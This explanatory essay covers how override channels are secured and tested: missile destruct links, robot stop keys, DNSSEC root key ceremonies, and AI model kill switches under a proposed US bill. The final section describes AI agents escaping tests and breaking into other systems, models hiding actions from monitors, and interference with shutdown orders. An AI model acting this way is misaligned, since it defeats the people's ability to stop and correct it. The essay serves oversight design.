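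Transmission therefore takes only a small part of the total time. Allen and Levin estimate that a missile takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia from a silo and about 15 from a submarine, and that hot gas around the warhead blocks radio for most of the last minute. For a submarine's missile, that leaves nearly 14 minutes to detect the launch, establish that nobody authorised it, reach the president and get a decision.

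The simplest method would be to destroy the missile while its engines were firing, with the same explosives as on a test flight. But the engines burn for only about five minutes, and the decision could easily take longer. After the engines stop, the warheads travel separately, so each would need its own receiver and a way to be destroyed. Frankel expects these changes and the satellites to account for most of the cost.

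### Can an enemy guess or steal the code?

Each missile would hold a random number of 32 bits and destroy itself on receiving the same number. If it accepts only 100 tries, a guesser succeeds with probability

$$\frac{100}{2^{32}} \approx 0.000000023,$$

or about 2 in 100 million.

Limiting the number of tries would let someone who wanted a rogue missile to reach its target use up the allowance with 100 wrong codes and block the real destruct command. The space agencies rejected such limits for spacecraft for the same reason. Even without a limit, guessing would be unlikely to work, because Frankel's receiver takes in only 160 bits a second, or 3,000 codes in ten minutes. Someone guessing for ten minutes would have about a one in 1.4 million chance of finding a given missile's code. Against 400 missiles with different codes, the chance of finding at least one code would be about one in 3,600,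 and a successful guesser would almost certainly destroy only one missile.

An attacker is much more likely to succeed by stealing a code than by guessing it, so Frankel would change the codes regularly. The missile field would generate a new code and send it to the control centre encrypted with a *one-time pad*, a random key that both places already hold. Suppose the new code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The field compares them bit by bit and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, which gives 010011. The control centre does the same with 010011 and its own copy of the key to recover 011010. An eavesdropper who sees only 010011 learns nothing about the code, because every six-bit code is still equally likely.

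The key must protect only one code. If it were reused, a spy who had learned last month's code and recorded last month's message could work out the key from the two and read this month's code. The Air Force would therefore need a supply of new keys at every missile field, and each delivery would be another chance to steal them.

To guard against theft at the top, where many codes would be held together, Frankel proposes keeping them in separate fortified places. The table shows the effect for 400 missiles, roughly the number of American land-based missiles on duty. It assumes a spy has a 5% chance of getting into each store, independently of the others. In the last row, each group's codes are split into three shares, any two of which are enough to recover them.

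| Where the destruct codes are | Chance of losing some missiles | Chance of losing all 400 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 5% | 5% | 20 missiles |
| Eight stores, 50 missiles each | 34% | 1 in 26 billion | 20 missiles |
| Eight groups, split codes, 24 stores | 5.7% | Practically nil | 3 missiles |

Keeping the codes in eight stores instead of one leaves the average loss unchanged, but it makes a small theft much more likely and a total one almost impossible. That is better for a deterrent, since 350 missiles deter about as well as 400. Splitting each code between two stores then reduces the small thefts too. However, both stores must respond while the missile is still in flight, so a delay at either one makes a failure to stop it more likely.

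The figures that make an attack look almost impossible assume that the receivers would fail independently, but SAC feared a common cause. If the same company builds all 400 receivers, a flaw or hidden function in the design could let an enemy trigger them without any code.

With digital signatures, the missile would store only a public key, so a spy at the missile field or the factory would find no code to copy. A typical 512-bit signature would take about three seconds to send at Frankel's transmission speed. An insider could still try to replace the public key, and the secret key in the control centre would still need protection.

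### Faulty receivers

If one receiver in a thousand fired its charges by mistake during a flight, a salvo of 400 missiles would lose less than half a missile on average, which hardly matters to deterrence. A charge going off on the ground, next to a nuclear warhead and the people maintaining it, would be far more serious. Frankel's receivers would reduce this danger by accepting a destruct code only briefly, but they would still exchange test messages and new codes with the control centre while the missile sat in its launcher.

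Frankel found retired submarine commanders "extremely uncomfortable" with destruct links, mainly because they would make weapons more complicated and less reliable. They disliked launch locks even more. A lock can prevent a commander from firing, whereas a destruct link acts only after the commander's job is done. Frankel hoped this preference might overcome resistance to controls on naval weapons, while admitting that locks would be much cheaper.

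### Would the other side believe it?

Destroying the missile prevents a war only if the country it is flying towards doesn't retaliate first. The cheapest method, a signal that disarms the warhead, wouldn't prevent retaliation because that country couldn't see that it had worked. An ordinary explosion would show up on radar, but Frankel concedes that a country could stage one and leave the warhead intact and on course.

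Frankel's most convincing option is a deliberately weak nuclear explosion far out in space, which the target country's satellites could recognise by its X-rays. The launching country would announce the time, position and path over a hotline so that the target country knew where to look. This would be good evidence, but it requires setting off a nuclear weapon while the target country is deciding whether it is under attack. The target country might also wonder whether the announcement was a trick to delay its response, and it would have to wait, perhaps for most of the flight, to check.

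Cruise missiles are easier to override after launch because they take hours to reach their targets, and a command could divert one over an ocean, make it climb high enough for radar to detect, and switch on a beacon.

### Switching the link off for war

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel's answer was a second code that would permanently disable the destruct receiver. The receivers would stay active in peacetime and during a crisis, when an unauthorised launch is most likely. Once the president had irrevocably decided on war, the control centre would send the disable code, making stolen destruct codes useless.

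This is a clever answer to SAC, but it requires another message to get through in wartime. A missile that doesn't receive the disable code flies with its receiver on. The code could travel with the launch order, which has to reach the missile anyway, but then anyone who forged a launch order would also disable the protection against forged launches. Frankel would therefore keep the disable codes at a high level even when lower commanders had the power to launch. If war had cut those commanders off from headquarters, their missiles would stay exposed.

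Whether to leave the receivers on is hardest to decide in a *launch on warning*, when a country fires because it believes enemy missiles are already coming. A president with about six minutes to decide would gain roughly 20 more if the missiles could be destroyed in flight, so Frankel would leave the receivers on. But if the warning is true, the missiles would be flying with their receivers on against an enemy who may hold the codes. Keeping the chance to reverse a mistake therefore means giving up Bundy's guarantee.

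The extra time might also encourage leaders to launch sooner. Frankel mentions the worry that a president could "play chicken" with missiles that can be stopped, but thinks the record of the previous 40 years makes this unlikely. Leaders in those years could not stop a missile after launch, so their caution is weak evidence of how they would behave if they could.

Allen and Levin cite the false alarm of 1983 as an example, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite report of American missiles was wrong. They argue that if the Soviet Union had fired back, its commanders would have discovered the mistake within minutes. A destruct link would have let them destroy their missiles in flight. But the United States would have seen the missiles coming, and a Soviet destruct command could not have stopped an American counterattack.

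### Interceptors, new radio links and cyberattacks

In 1988, Senator Sam Nunn instead proposed a small system of interceptors against accidental launches. Interceptors need no receiver on the missile, so they add no code for a spy to steal, and they also work against missiles from countries that have no destruct link. But they have to hit a warhead in flight, and a rival may suspect they are meant to block its retaliation after a first strike.

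Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who heads a technology company, revived the idea of a destruct command in 2024. They want the Pentagon to include one in Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman III. The link they propose would carry messages only to the missile, which could blow itself up, steer into outer space or disarm its warhead, depending on how far it had travelled. They argue that officials have underestimated how well modern cryptography, radio design and chip manufacturing can keep an enemy out.

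They also suggest programming the codes immediately before launch, so that spies have little time to steal them. But in an unauthorised launch, a rogue crew could be doing the programming and could load a code that nobody else knew. To prevent this, headquarters would have to supply the codes and the missile would have to be built so that it could not launch without one, which would make it depend on yet another message.

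Research on cyberattacks supports both sides. Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, separates attacks that disable nuclear weapons from attacks that cause somebody to use them, and notes that protecting against one can make the other easier. Futter thinks that the United States and Russia, and to a lesser extent China, put protection against disabling attacks first. SAC had the same priority, which leaves more openings for someone trying to provoke a launch or forge a launch order.

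In the 1990s, investigators discovered a back door into the naval broadcast system that carries launch orders to submarines. In October 2010, an Air Force base in Wyoming temporarily lost control of 50 Minuteman missiles, and Blair argued that hackers might have been able to exploit this to cause a launch. A destruct link would offer some protection against such a launch, provided that the hackers hadn't compromised the link too.

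But when Futter was writing, American officials were considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles before launch. A country that expects its rivals to do this has good reason not to add a receiver whose only purpose is to destroy its own missiles. Futter also quotes a head of US Strategic Command who thought the command system's age might protect it against the latest hacking techniques. Sentinel will lose some of that protection whether or not it gets a destruct command.

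### How much risk can deterrence bear?

Engineers could settle part of this dispute. Nobody seems to contest that guessing the code is hopeless or that the transmitter is feasible. Tests could show how often receivers fail, and hired attackers could look for flaws in the design, although they could never prove that none remained.

Even a measured failure rate would be hard to interpret, because the public doesn't know how reliable the weapons are now. According to the Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the US military estimates the chance that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry it out, but doesn't combine this with the reliability of the weapons themselves. The overall chance that an order leads to a successful strike is therefore unknown, and a critic who objects that a receiver would lower it by 1% has no baseline for that figure.

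The rest of the disagreement is about which disaster to accept more of. Let $u$ be the yearly chance of an unauthorised or mistaken launch, $e$ the chance that the link destroys the missile in time and prevents a war, and $L$ the harm otherwise. Let $c$ be the yearly chance that an enemy captures the link and exploits it, and $D$ the harm that follows. The link is worth having when

$$u \times e \times L > c \times D.$$

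If the two harms are equal and the link works half the time, a destruct link is worth fitting only if capture is less than half as likely as an unauthorised launch. Nobody knows either probability. No country is known to have launched an armed nuclear missile without authority since the Minuteman entered service in 1962, but 64 years without a case is compatible with any rate up to about 4.6% a year. Frankel suspected that during the Cold War an unauthorised launch was about as likely as an authorised one. The chance of capture is even harder to estimate, because a spy who stole the codes would keep the theft secret until a war.

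Limiting $D$ is easier. About half of America's active nuclear arsenal is on submarines. If only the land-based missiles had destruct links, an enemy with every code would still face retaliation from the sea, and SAC's objection that one theft could disable everything would be much weaker. A missile launched from a submarine without authorisation still couldn't be destroyed remotely, but this seems a better compromise than putting the link on every missile or on none.

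Any country that installs a link takes on the risk that the link will be captured, while much of the benefit goes to the people its missiles are aimed at. Frankel recognised that each side would gain from the other's links and suggested that the two superpowers share the satellites, with each keeping its own circuits secret. Such an agreement would need a way to check that the other side's receivers were switched on without revealing to inspectors how to trigger them.

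## How can an override be tested, and restored after its keys are stolen?

Most override channels can fail without anyone noticing unless someone tests them. A destruct receiver on a nuclear missile might wait 30 years for a command, and the missile's daily upkeep wouldn't show whether it still worked. If the relay that should cut a delivery robot's motor is stuck, the robot makes its deliveries normally, and the fault stays hidden until someone presses Stop and the robot keeps moving.

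A fault of this kind surprised the staff of IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which looks after one of the internet's most important keys. On 11 February 2020, the day before they were due to use the key, they found during routine maintenance that they couldn't open one of the safes (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). A locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020). IANA had time to wait and a complete replica facility in Virginia, but an operator who discovers a stuck relay while robot 14 is rolling towards a trench has neither.

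### How often to test

A *proof test* is a periodic test meant to reveal hidden faults. Engineers who follow IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, use a simple approximation to decide how often to run one. Let $\lambda$ be the number of hidden failures a year and $\tau$ the time between tests, in years. A fault is equally likely to occur at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability that the stop fails when somebody needs it is therefore about

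$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda \tau}{2}.$$

PFD stands for *probability of failure on demand*. The approximation holds when $\lambda\tau$ is small, each test finds every fault, and repairs are immediate. With 0.02 hidden failures a year, or one in 50 years, a yearly test gives a PFD of 1% and a monthly test about 0.08%.

A second channel helps less than one might expect. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of slides on the standard, gives a formula for two channels when either can stop the machine. Leaving out repair times and faults that the equipment detects by itself, it reduces to

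$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\left[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau\right]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of failures with a common cause, which disable both channels at once. If $\beta$ is 10%, a yearly test gives 0.011% from independent failures and 0.1% from the common cause.

| Design | Yearly test | Monthly test |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 0.08% |
| Two channels, 10% common cause | 0.11% | 0.008% |

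One channel tested monthly is therefore slightly more reliable than two channels tested yearly, and probably cheaper. A third channel would barely reduce the 0.11%, because nine-tenths of that figure comes from failures that would presumably disable the third channel too.

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* adds two terms to the simple formula. One is the time the stop is unavailable during testing or repair. If each test disables the stop for an hour while the robot keeps working, monthly tests make it unavailable 0.14% of the time, more than the hidden faults they leave. Weekly tests would cut the share from hidden faults to 0.02% but raise the share from testing to 0.59%, making the stop less reliable overall. The company can avoid this by parking the robot during the test.

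The other term covers failures that no test reveals, such as a brake that holds on the depot's dry floor but slips on an icy slope. If the chance of such a failure is 0.5%, no testing schedule can bring the total below that.

### What a complete test includes

In an unannounced test on a night shift, a supervisor asks whoever is on duty to stop robot 14, which is carrying a full load down a ramp. The operator has to find the robot on the screen and send the stop command from the usual terminal, with their own credential, over the network the robot is using at that moment. Someone standing at a safe distance measures how far the robot rolls and checks that the control room's screen shows "stopped" only when the wheels are still.

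An end-to-end test of an override covers the person, the credential, the link, the verifier, the actuator and the confirmed safe state. A test that skips any of these misses faults in that part. An engineer who tests with a master password won't notice that the night operator's login has expired, and a test on a parked robot shows that the relay opens but not whether the brake can stop a moving one.

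Complete tests are expensive, so a company might have software check most of the channel every month and run the complete test, which stops a moving robot, only once a year. If the monthly check finds 70% of faults and the yearly test finds the rest, the average probability of failure is about 0.36%. The 30% of faults found only by the yearly test account for most of this probability.

The verifier also needs to be tested with orders the robot should refuse, because a verifier that accepts everything will pass any test made up of genuine orders. The tester should send a recording of an old order, an order for another robot, an order from a dismissed employee and a release signed with a stop key.

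A small company can't run enough tests to measure how often a stop fails. To be 95% confident that a stop fails less than once in a thousand times, it needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. One robot tested monthly would take 250 years to complete them. A fleet of 250 identical robots would take a year, but those tests could miss a fault that appears only after five years of wear.

### Faults that someone causes on purpose

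The formula treats failures as accidents that happen at random times. An attacker can disable the stop an hour before causing the emergency, so the fault is hidden for an hour instead of half the test interval, and even a daily test would usually miss it. The intruders at the Saudi petrochemical plant had altered the safety controllers in advance, which gives a test more chance of finding the change. But someone who can rewrite a controller can also make it behave normally during tests, especially if the tests follow a fixed schedule.

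A stop with a failure probability of 0.08% may still be easy for an attacker to defeat, because that figure covers hardware faults such as worn relays and corroded contacts. It would be the same if the robot accepted commands from anyone.

*Exercises* test how people and procedures cope. The company might announce at three in the morning that someone has stolen the release key, then see whether the duty manager answers the phone, the list of numbers is current and anyone knows where the spare key is. If exercises are frequent, an operator may mistake a real emergency for another drill, which is one more reason to stop the robot before checking whether the emergency is real.

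In a *red-team test*, the company hires people to attack it. They might start with a stolen terminal or a junior employee's password and try to get a robot released. If they succeed, the company learns what to repair, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the override is secure. If the red team makes 30 deceptive calls and no operator falls for one, operators could still fall for as many as 10% of such calls, and a more patient attacker may do better. The company should also record how long it took to notice the attack, because that delay affects how much a thief could do before recovery begins.

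### The internet's root key

IANA's key belongs to the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that *resolvers*, the computers that look up names, can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts with a single *root key*, and every resolver that checks signatures stores a copy of the key's public half. DNSSEC is not an override channel, but its operators, like those of any large fleet, have to guard one rarely used secret key and be able to replace its public half on machines all over the world.

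The root key stays in guarded facilities in California and Virginia. About every three months, at a *key ceremony*, it signs the public part of a working key. Verisign holds the working key and uses it to sign the everyday data. If a thief stole the working key, a new ceremony could approve another without any change to the resolvers. The robot company could likewise keep a root key in a safe and use it only to approve the keys for each shift.

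Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the device that holds the root key will sign only after three of seven *crypto officers* have inserted their credentials. All seven come from outside Verisign and ICANN, the organisation responsible for IANA. Encrypted backups of the key are stored in the facilities, and restoring one takes five of the seven shares of its decryption key, each held by a different outsider. The higher number makes sense because a restored key could work on a device outside the guarded rooms.

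Backup copies make a key less likely to be lost but more likely to be stolen. Suppose each copy or share of a key has a 5% chance of being lost in a year and a 1% chance of being stolen. Keeping three copies cuts the chance of losing them all to about 0.01%, but raises the chance that at least one is stolen to about 3%. If the key is instead split into three shares, any two of which recover it, the chance of losing the key is about 0.7% and the chance of a thief recovering it is about 0.03%, both lower than for a single copy.

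The robot company should keep many copies of the stop key, because losing it would be worse than having it stolen. It should keep few or no copies of the release key, since theft is the greater risk for that key.

Backups need proof tests too. IANA requires each shareholder to prove once a year that they still have their share. Otherwise, three shares could be lost one at a time over a decade, and nobody would find out until the backup was needed.

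### Recovering from a theft

Suppose robot 14's log shows a release with a valid signature that no terminal sent. Somebody has probably copied the release key.

The company first has to bring the robots to a safe state without relying on the stolen key. A stop command signed with the separate stop key works immediately, but the thief can then release each robot. Withholding the keep-alive signal keeps the robots stopped as long as the thief can't forge that signal too. Sending someone to switch off every robot by hand is the most reliable method, but it takes the longest.

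Next, the company *revokes* the stolen key by telling the robots to stop trusting it. If the fleet uses one key to sign everything, revoking it before the robots have stopped would leave them moving with nobody able to command them.

The robots must be able to tell a genuine revocation from a forged one. DNS resolvers that update their trusted keys automatically will accept a revocation of the root key only if that same key signed it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) acknowledges that, as a result, nobody can revoke a lost key. Resolver operators would then have to install the new key by hand. The robot company can avoid this by giving each robot a spare public key from the start. The matching private key stays in a safe and signs only revocations and replacements.

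The new keys must be generated on clean equipment. If the thief copied the old key from an infected terminal, a new key generated there could be stolen the same way.

A thief who controlled a robot for a week may have changed its software or added their own key to its list, and replacing the company's keys won't undo either change. Mechanics should therefore reinstall the software from a trusted copy, compare the list of keys with the company's records, check that the robot rejects the stolen key and repeat the complete stop test. The company can then release a few robots on quiet streets and watch them for a day before it restarts the rest.

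Replacing stolen keys is much easier when the whole fleet can be parked. IANA can't shut down the internet while it replaces a root key. If IANA switched to a new root key immediately, every resolver without it would stop working, but until the switch, resolvers would keep trusting the stolen key. IANA aims to publish an interim key within 48 hours and then give at least 30 days' notice before relying on it. A ceremony within 90 days would produce the permanent key.

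If a key is lost rather than stolen, staff would discover the loss at the next ceremony at the latest, when at least 33 days' worth of signatures would remain. Producing a new key would take two days and giving notice another 30, which could leave only one day to spare.

Resolvers that update themselves also wait 30 days before they trust a new root key, even though the old one has signed it. Without the wait, a thief with the old key could immediately install their own. The wait gives the owner a chance to notice the theft and revoke the old key, but it also delays a genuine emergency replacement by 30 days.

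### Who may replace the keys?

Replacing keys is the most powerful override in the system because it determines whose stop and release commands the system will accept from then on. It should need at least as many approvals as a release.

The power to replace keys has to work when the usual people and keys are missing, so it tends to bypass the quorum that protects everything else. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers what happens when the crypto officers can't attend and the signatures are about to expire. Staff may then drill open the deposit boxes that hold the officers' credentials, while filming themselves. The PIN would not stop them, because IANA's policy sets the same PIN for every card and prints it. If staff can't reach either facility, they may generate a temporary root key somewhere else.

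The temporary key is less worrying because resolvers won't trust it until their operators or software suppliers install it, whereas signatures made with drilled-out credentials work everywhere immediately. If those credentials are used, the outsiders' control over the key depends on the staff's good faith and the chance that somebody will notice misuse afterwards. IANA (2026) reported its sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception in the management of the root key. A clean audit is good evidence of how the key was managed in the past, but it can't prevent a bad signature.

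The pandemic forced IANA to choose among these options in the spring of 2020, when the crypto officers couldn't travel. In March, it consulted them and others about using three officers' credentials in their absence, either by having them send in the keys to their deposit boxes or by drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) replied that this would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. IANA chose to proceed with the officers' consent. Four of them sent in their keys, and staff stood in for them at the April ceremony, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020).

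That ceremony also produced enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three. This was sensible when nobody knew how long the lockdowns would last, but it weakened the officers' veto. They can object to IANA's actions by refusing to attend a ceremony, but with nine months of signatures already made, a refusal would have had no effect until the following year.

The robot company has several candidates for the job of replacing keys:

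- *The manufacturer* has the staff and tools, but could then take over the robots at any time, which is what worried Ruter about its buses.
- *A mechanic at the depot* can replace keys only on a robot within reach. A dishonest one could capture a few robots but hardly the fleet, and the work is slow.
- *A quorum of managers* can update every robot within minutes, so a thief who captures the quorum captures the fleet.

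A reasonable arrangement would let mechanics replace keys at the depot and let four of the five managers replace them remotely, after a one-day delay during which any manager can object. The robots would stay parked that day, so the delay would only disrupt deliveries.

### Machines that missed the change

IANA replaced the DNS root key in October 2026, for only the second time since 2010. Because the change was planned and not prompted by a theft, it is a good guide to how many machines would still lack the new key after an emergency replacement. The new key had been in the DNS since January 2025, and most resolvers that update themselves should have trusted it a month later.

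Nobody could tell before the rollover how many resolvers were ready. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), more than 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they trust had the new key in July 2026. APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, tested from the users' side in April and found that fewer than 20% of users behind resolvers that check signatures seemed to have the new key (*Rolling the root key*, 2026). APNIC thought this result improbable and blamed its method, which relies on an ambiguous error message.

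The optimists were right about the root zone key change. ICANN announced four days later that it had gone as planned and that some systems were affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions only isolated cases, including older mail servers that could no longer look up signed domains.

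*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) describes a year-old ASUS router that, on 12 October, after the key change, could still look up Reddit's main address but not the addresses for the site's images. The router had the manufacturer's latest software, released six weeks earlier, which contained only the old key. Every lookup before the change had succeeded, so no test with the old key could have exposed the fault. For the same reason, the robot company should occasionally send each robot a harmless message signed with the spare key.

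Some resolvers have the opposite fault and keep trusting a key they should have dropped. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still held the first root key, which IANA revoked in 2019. In March 2025 the figure was about 0.5%. APNIC suggests that software updates may still contain old copies of the key. IANA's policy is to destroy the secret half of a retired key, so a thief should have nothing to use. But if a key were revoked because it had been stolen, every machine that missed the revocation would still accept whatever the thief signed with it.

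When a key change fails, operators come under pressure to stop checking signatures. In 2026 a failed change made Albania's .al addresses unreachable through resolvers that check signatures. Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver, restored access by skipping the check for .al and marked its answers to show this, according to its *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* (2026). That was probably right for websites. Skipping the check might be acceptable for orders that stop a robot, but if a failed key change also turned off the check on release orders, an attacker could deliberately make a key change fail and then release the robots without a key.

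A robot that has been in storage for six months may have missed a key revocation, and it can't detect that it did. When it comes out of storage, it should accept a stop command signed with an old key, since a thief could do little harm by stopping a robot on a depot floor. It should refuse every release command until a mechanic has checked its keys. Each list of keys also needs a version number that can only go up, or a thief could reload last year's list and bring the stolen key back into use.

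## Who could order an AI model shut down, and how would the order be checked?

An AI model is harder to locate than a delivery company's robots, which the company owns and can find. Anyone who has the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can copy them like any other file. A popular model also runs as many copies at once, often on computers that its developer only rents, so anyone who wants to stop it must first decide which computers to stop it on.

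### Five places to stop a model

Suppose the delivery company uses an AI agent to plan its robots' routes, and the agent starts breaking into other firms' computers to look for data on road closures. The agent works by sending requests to a model that an AI developer owns and runs on a cloud company's servers.

In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2026) sort possible ways to stop an AI model by level, from software down to hardware and buildings. They call whoever has technical control at a level the "intervention owner", and note that this may not be the developer. The table applies their approach to the planning agent.

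| Where | Who controls it | What stops | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The developer | The delivery company's requests to the model | Anything else the company uses the model for |
| Service | The developer | The model, for every customer | Work at hospitals, banks and other businesses that rely on it |
| Network | The cloud company or an internet provider | Traffic to and from chosen addresses | Anyone who shares those addresses |
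| Server | The cloud company | The copies on that machine | Other work on the machine, while copies elsewhere keep running |
| Data centre | Its operator | Everything in the building | Services that have nothing to do with the model |

At most levels, a shutdown can be narrow or broad. On a network, an operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and in a data centre it can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

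If the agent uses one known account, closing that account is probably enough to stop it. But if an agent has escaped from a test without its developer noticing, nobody may know which servers it is using. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping it could take several broad measures and much more coordination. Before giving any order, somebody has to work out where the incident is coming from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who controls that stop and how to reach them. Preparing a list of names and phone numbers in advance takes little effort and saves time during a break-in.

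The evidence needed before stopping also differs by level. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is real, $e$ the chance that the stop ends the incident in time, $H$ the harm it would prevent and $C$ the cost of stopping. The stop is worthwhile when

$$p \times e \times H > C.$$

Suppose the harm would be $1 billion. Closing the account costs $10,000 and works 60% of the time, since the agent may have found another way to reach a model. Shutting down the whole service for a day costs $100 million and works 95% of the time. Closing the account is then worthwhile if there is even a one in 60,000 chance that the alarm is real, while shutting down the service is worthwhile only if the chance is at least about 10.5%. An engineer who puts the chance at 2% should close the account immediately and leave the service running while somebody investigates.

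In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer says a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because it can be as simple as unplugging a cable, but calls doing the same worldwide almost impossible. The developer's own switches, such as closing accounts, also don't stop copies running on other people's computers after the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them.

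### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress (H.R. 9917), shows what a government shutdown order might involve. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

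The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others online and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The bill therefore doesn't seem to apply to a company that only publishes its weights for download.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

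- stop the model from running;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

DHS would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. An earlier version could let the delivery company keep planning routes while the newest model was off.

An emergency order would go through these steps:

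1. The company reports an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, consults the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. If the secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, DHS may order the company to take proportionate action.
3. The company acts as soon as practicable. It preserves the weights and the system's records, warns users where it can, and confirms to DHS that it has carried out the order.
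4. DHS checks this by audit, remote data or inspection, and reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court in Washington.

The check in step 4 is like measuring whether the robot's wheels have stopped instead of trusting a screen that reads "stopped". Inspectors can confirm that the company's servers are idle, but showing that no copy is running anywhere else would be much harder.

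Asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. DHS has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before DHS had to respond. The smallest company covered by the bill would lose nearly $10 million in revenue in that time, and its customers might lose far more.

A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. For a system that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum penalty would be more than 14 times daily revenue. But a system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in more each day than the penalty takes, so a large developer could find it cheaper to keep running. DHS could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order. This would probably worry a large developer more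 than the fine.

### Which incidents count?

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident. The first is interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and the second is a system hiding its actions from a monitor. The third is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

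That last definition is very broad. If the planning agent ignored an instruction to keep robots off a hospital's ambulance route, a lawyer could argue that this was a loss of control in a high-stakes setting. The secretary could then act before anyone was hurt, which is useful in a real emergency, but an official looking for a pretext could probably find one. The main limit is the requirement that action be proportionate.

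The bill may also be too narrow. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test. Broadband Breakfast adds that the test used an unreleased model, while the bill deals with systems that companies offer to others. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) nevertheless presents the bill as a response to that break-in. An escaped agent is arguably no longer in a test, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but a company shouldn't have to settle this while its agent is inside someone else's network.

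The reporting deadline also suits investigations better than emergencies. If a company took the full 15 days to report a break-in, DHS would learn of it too late to stop it. In a fast incident, the company will almost certainly have to order the first shutdown itself.

### How would a company know the order was real?

The bill as introduced sets no method for authenticating a shutdown order and doesn't require more than one official to approve it. It also has no rules on who inside the company may use the shutdown mechanism or how to protect it from intruders. DHS could cover these points in its rules or in the voluntary standards it would have to publish within 180 days, but the bill doesn't require it to.

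Suppose somebody who sounds like the director of CISA calls a developer at night and orders it to shut down its main model. Impostors have already used AI-generated voices to imitate senior American officials. Obeying a forged order would cut off every customer, but delaying a genuine one could cost the developer $20 million a day in penalties. The duty manager therefore has a reason to obey before checking, which a forger would exploit.

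The methods that work for robots would work here too. DHS could sign each order and give it a time limit, and the company could call back on a number already on file. While the manager makes the call, the company could suspend the account named in the order, which does little harm if the caller is a fraud. A ten-minute delay before shutting down the whole service seems acceptable in most cases, though perhaps not if an attack is spreading by the minute.

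Under the bill, the secretary must consult two other senior officials but doesn't need their consent, so one person effectively decides. If all three had to agree, and each were out of reach 10% of the time, they could issue an order only 73% of the time. If any two were enough, they could issue one 97% of the time, and a single rogue or deceived official could no longer order a shutdown alone.

Such a quorum would give less protection against a president who wanted to punish a company. The president can dismiss all three officials, so they belong to a single domain under Wu and colleagues' method of counting independent parties. A judge on call would be more independent. Judges already approve urgent search warrants at night, but few could tell from a technical report whether a model was out of control.

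The company's own control for shutting down the service needs similar protection, because an intruder who took it over could cause an outage as large as any DHS could order. The company could let one engineer on duty suspend an account but require two to shut down the service.

The bill also has no procedure for ending an order. If DHS withdrew one by telephone, a forged call could bring a dangerous model back into service. A restart order should therefore need at least as much proof as a shutdown order.

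The text also doesn't require companies to test their shutdown mechanism. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests its mechanism may not discover a defect until DHS orders a shutdown, and would then have 30 days to fix it. Requiring a yearly test on live servers would solve most of this problem, but would involve a short planned outage.

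### California, Britain and the European Union

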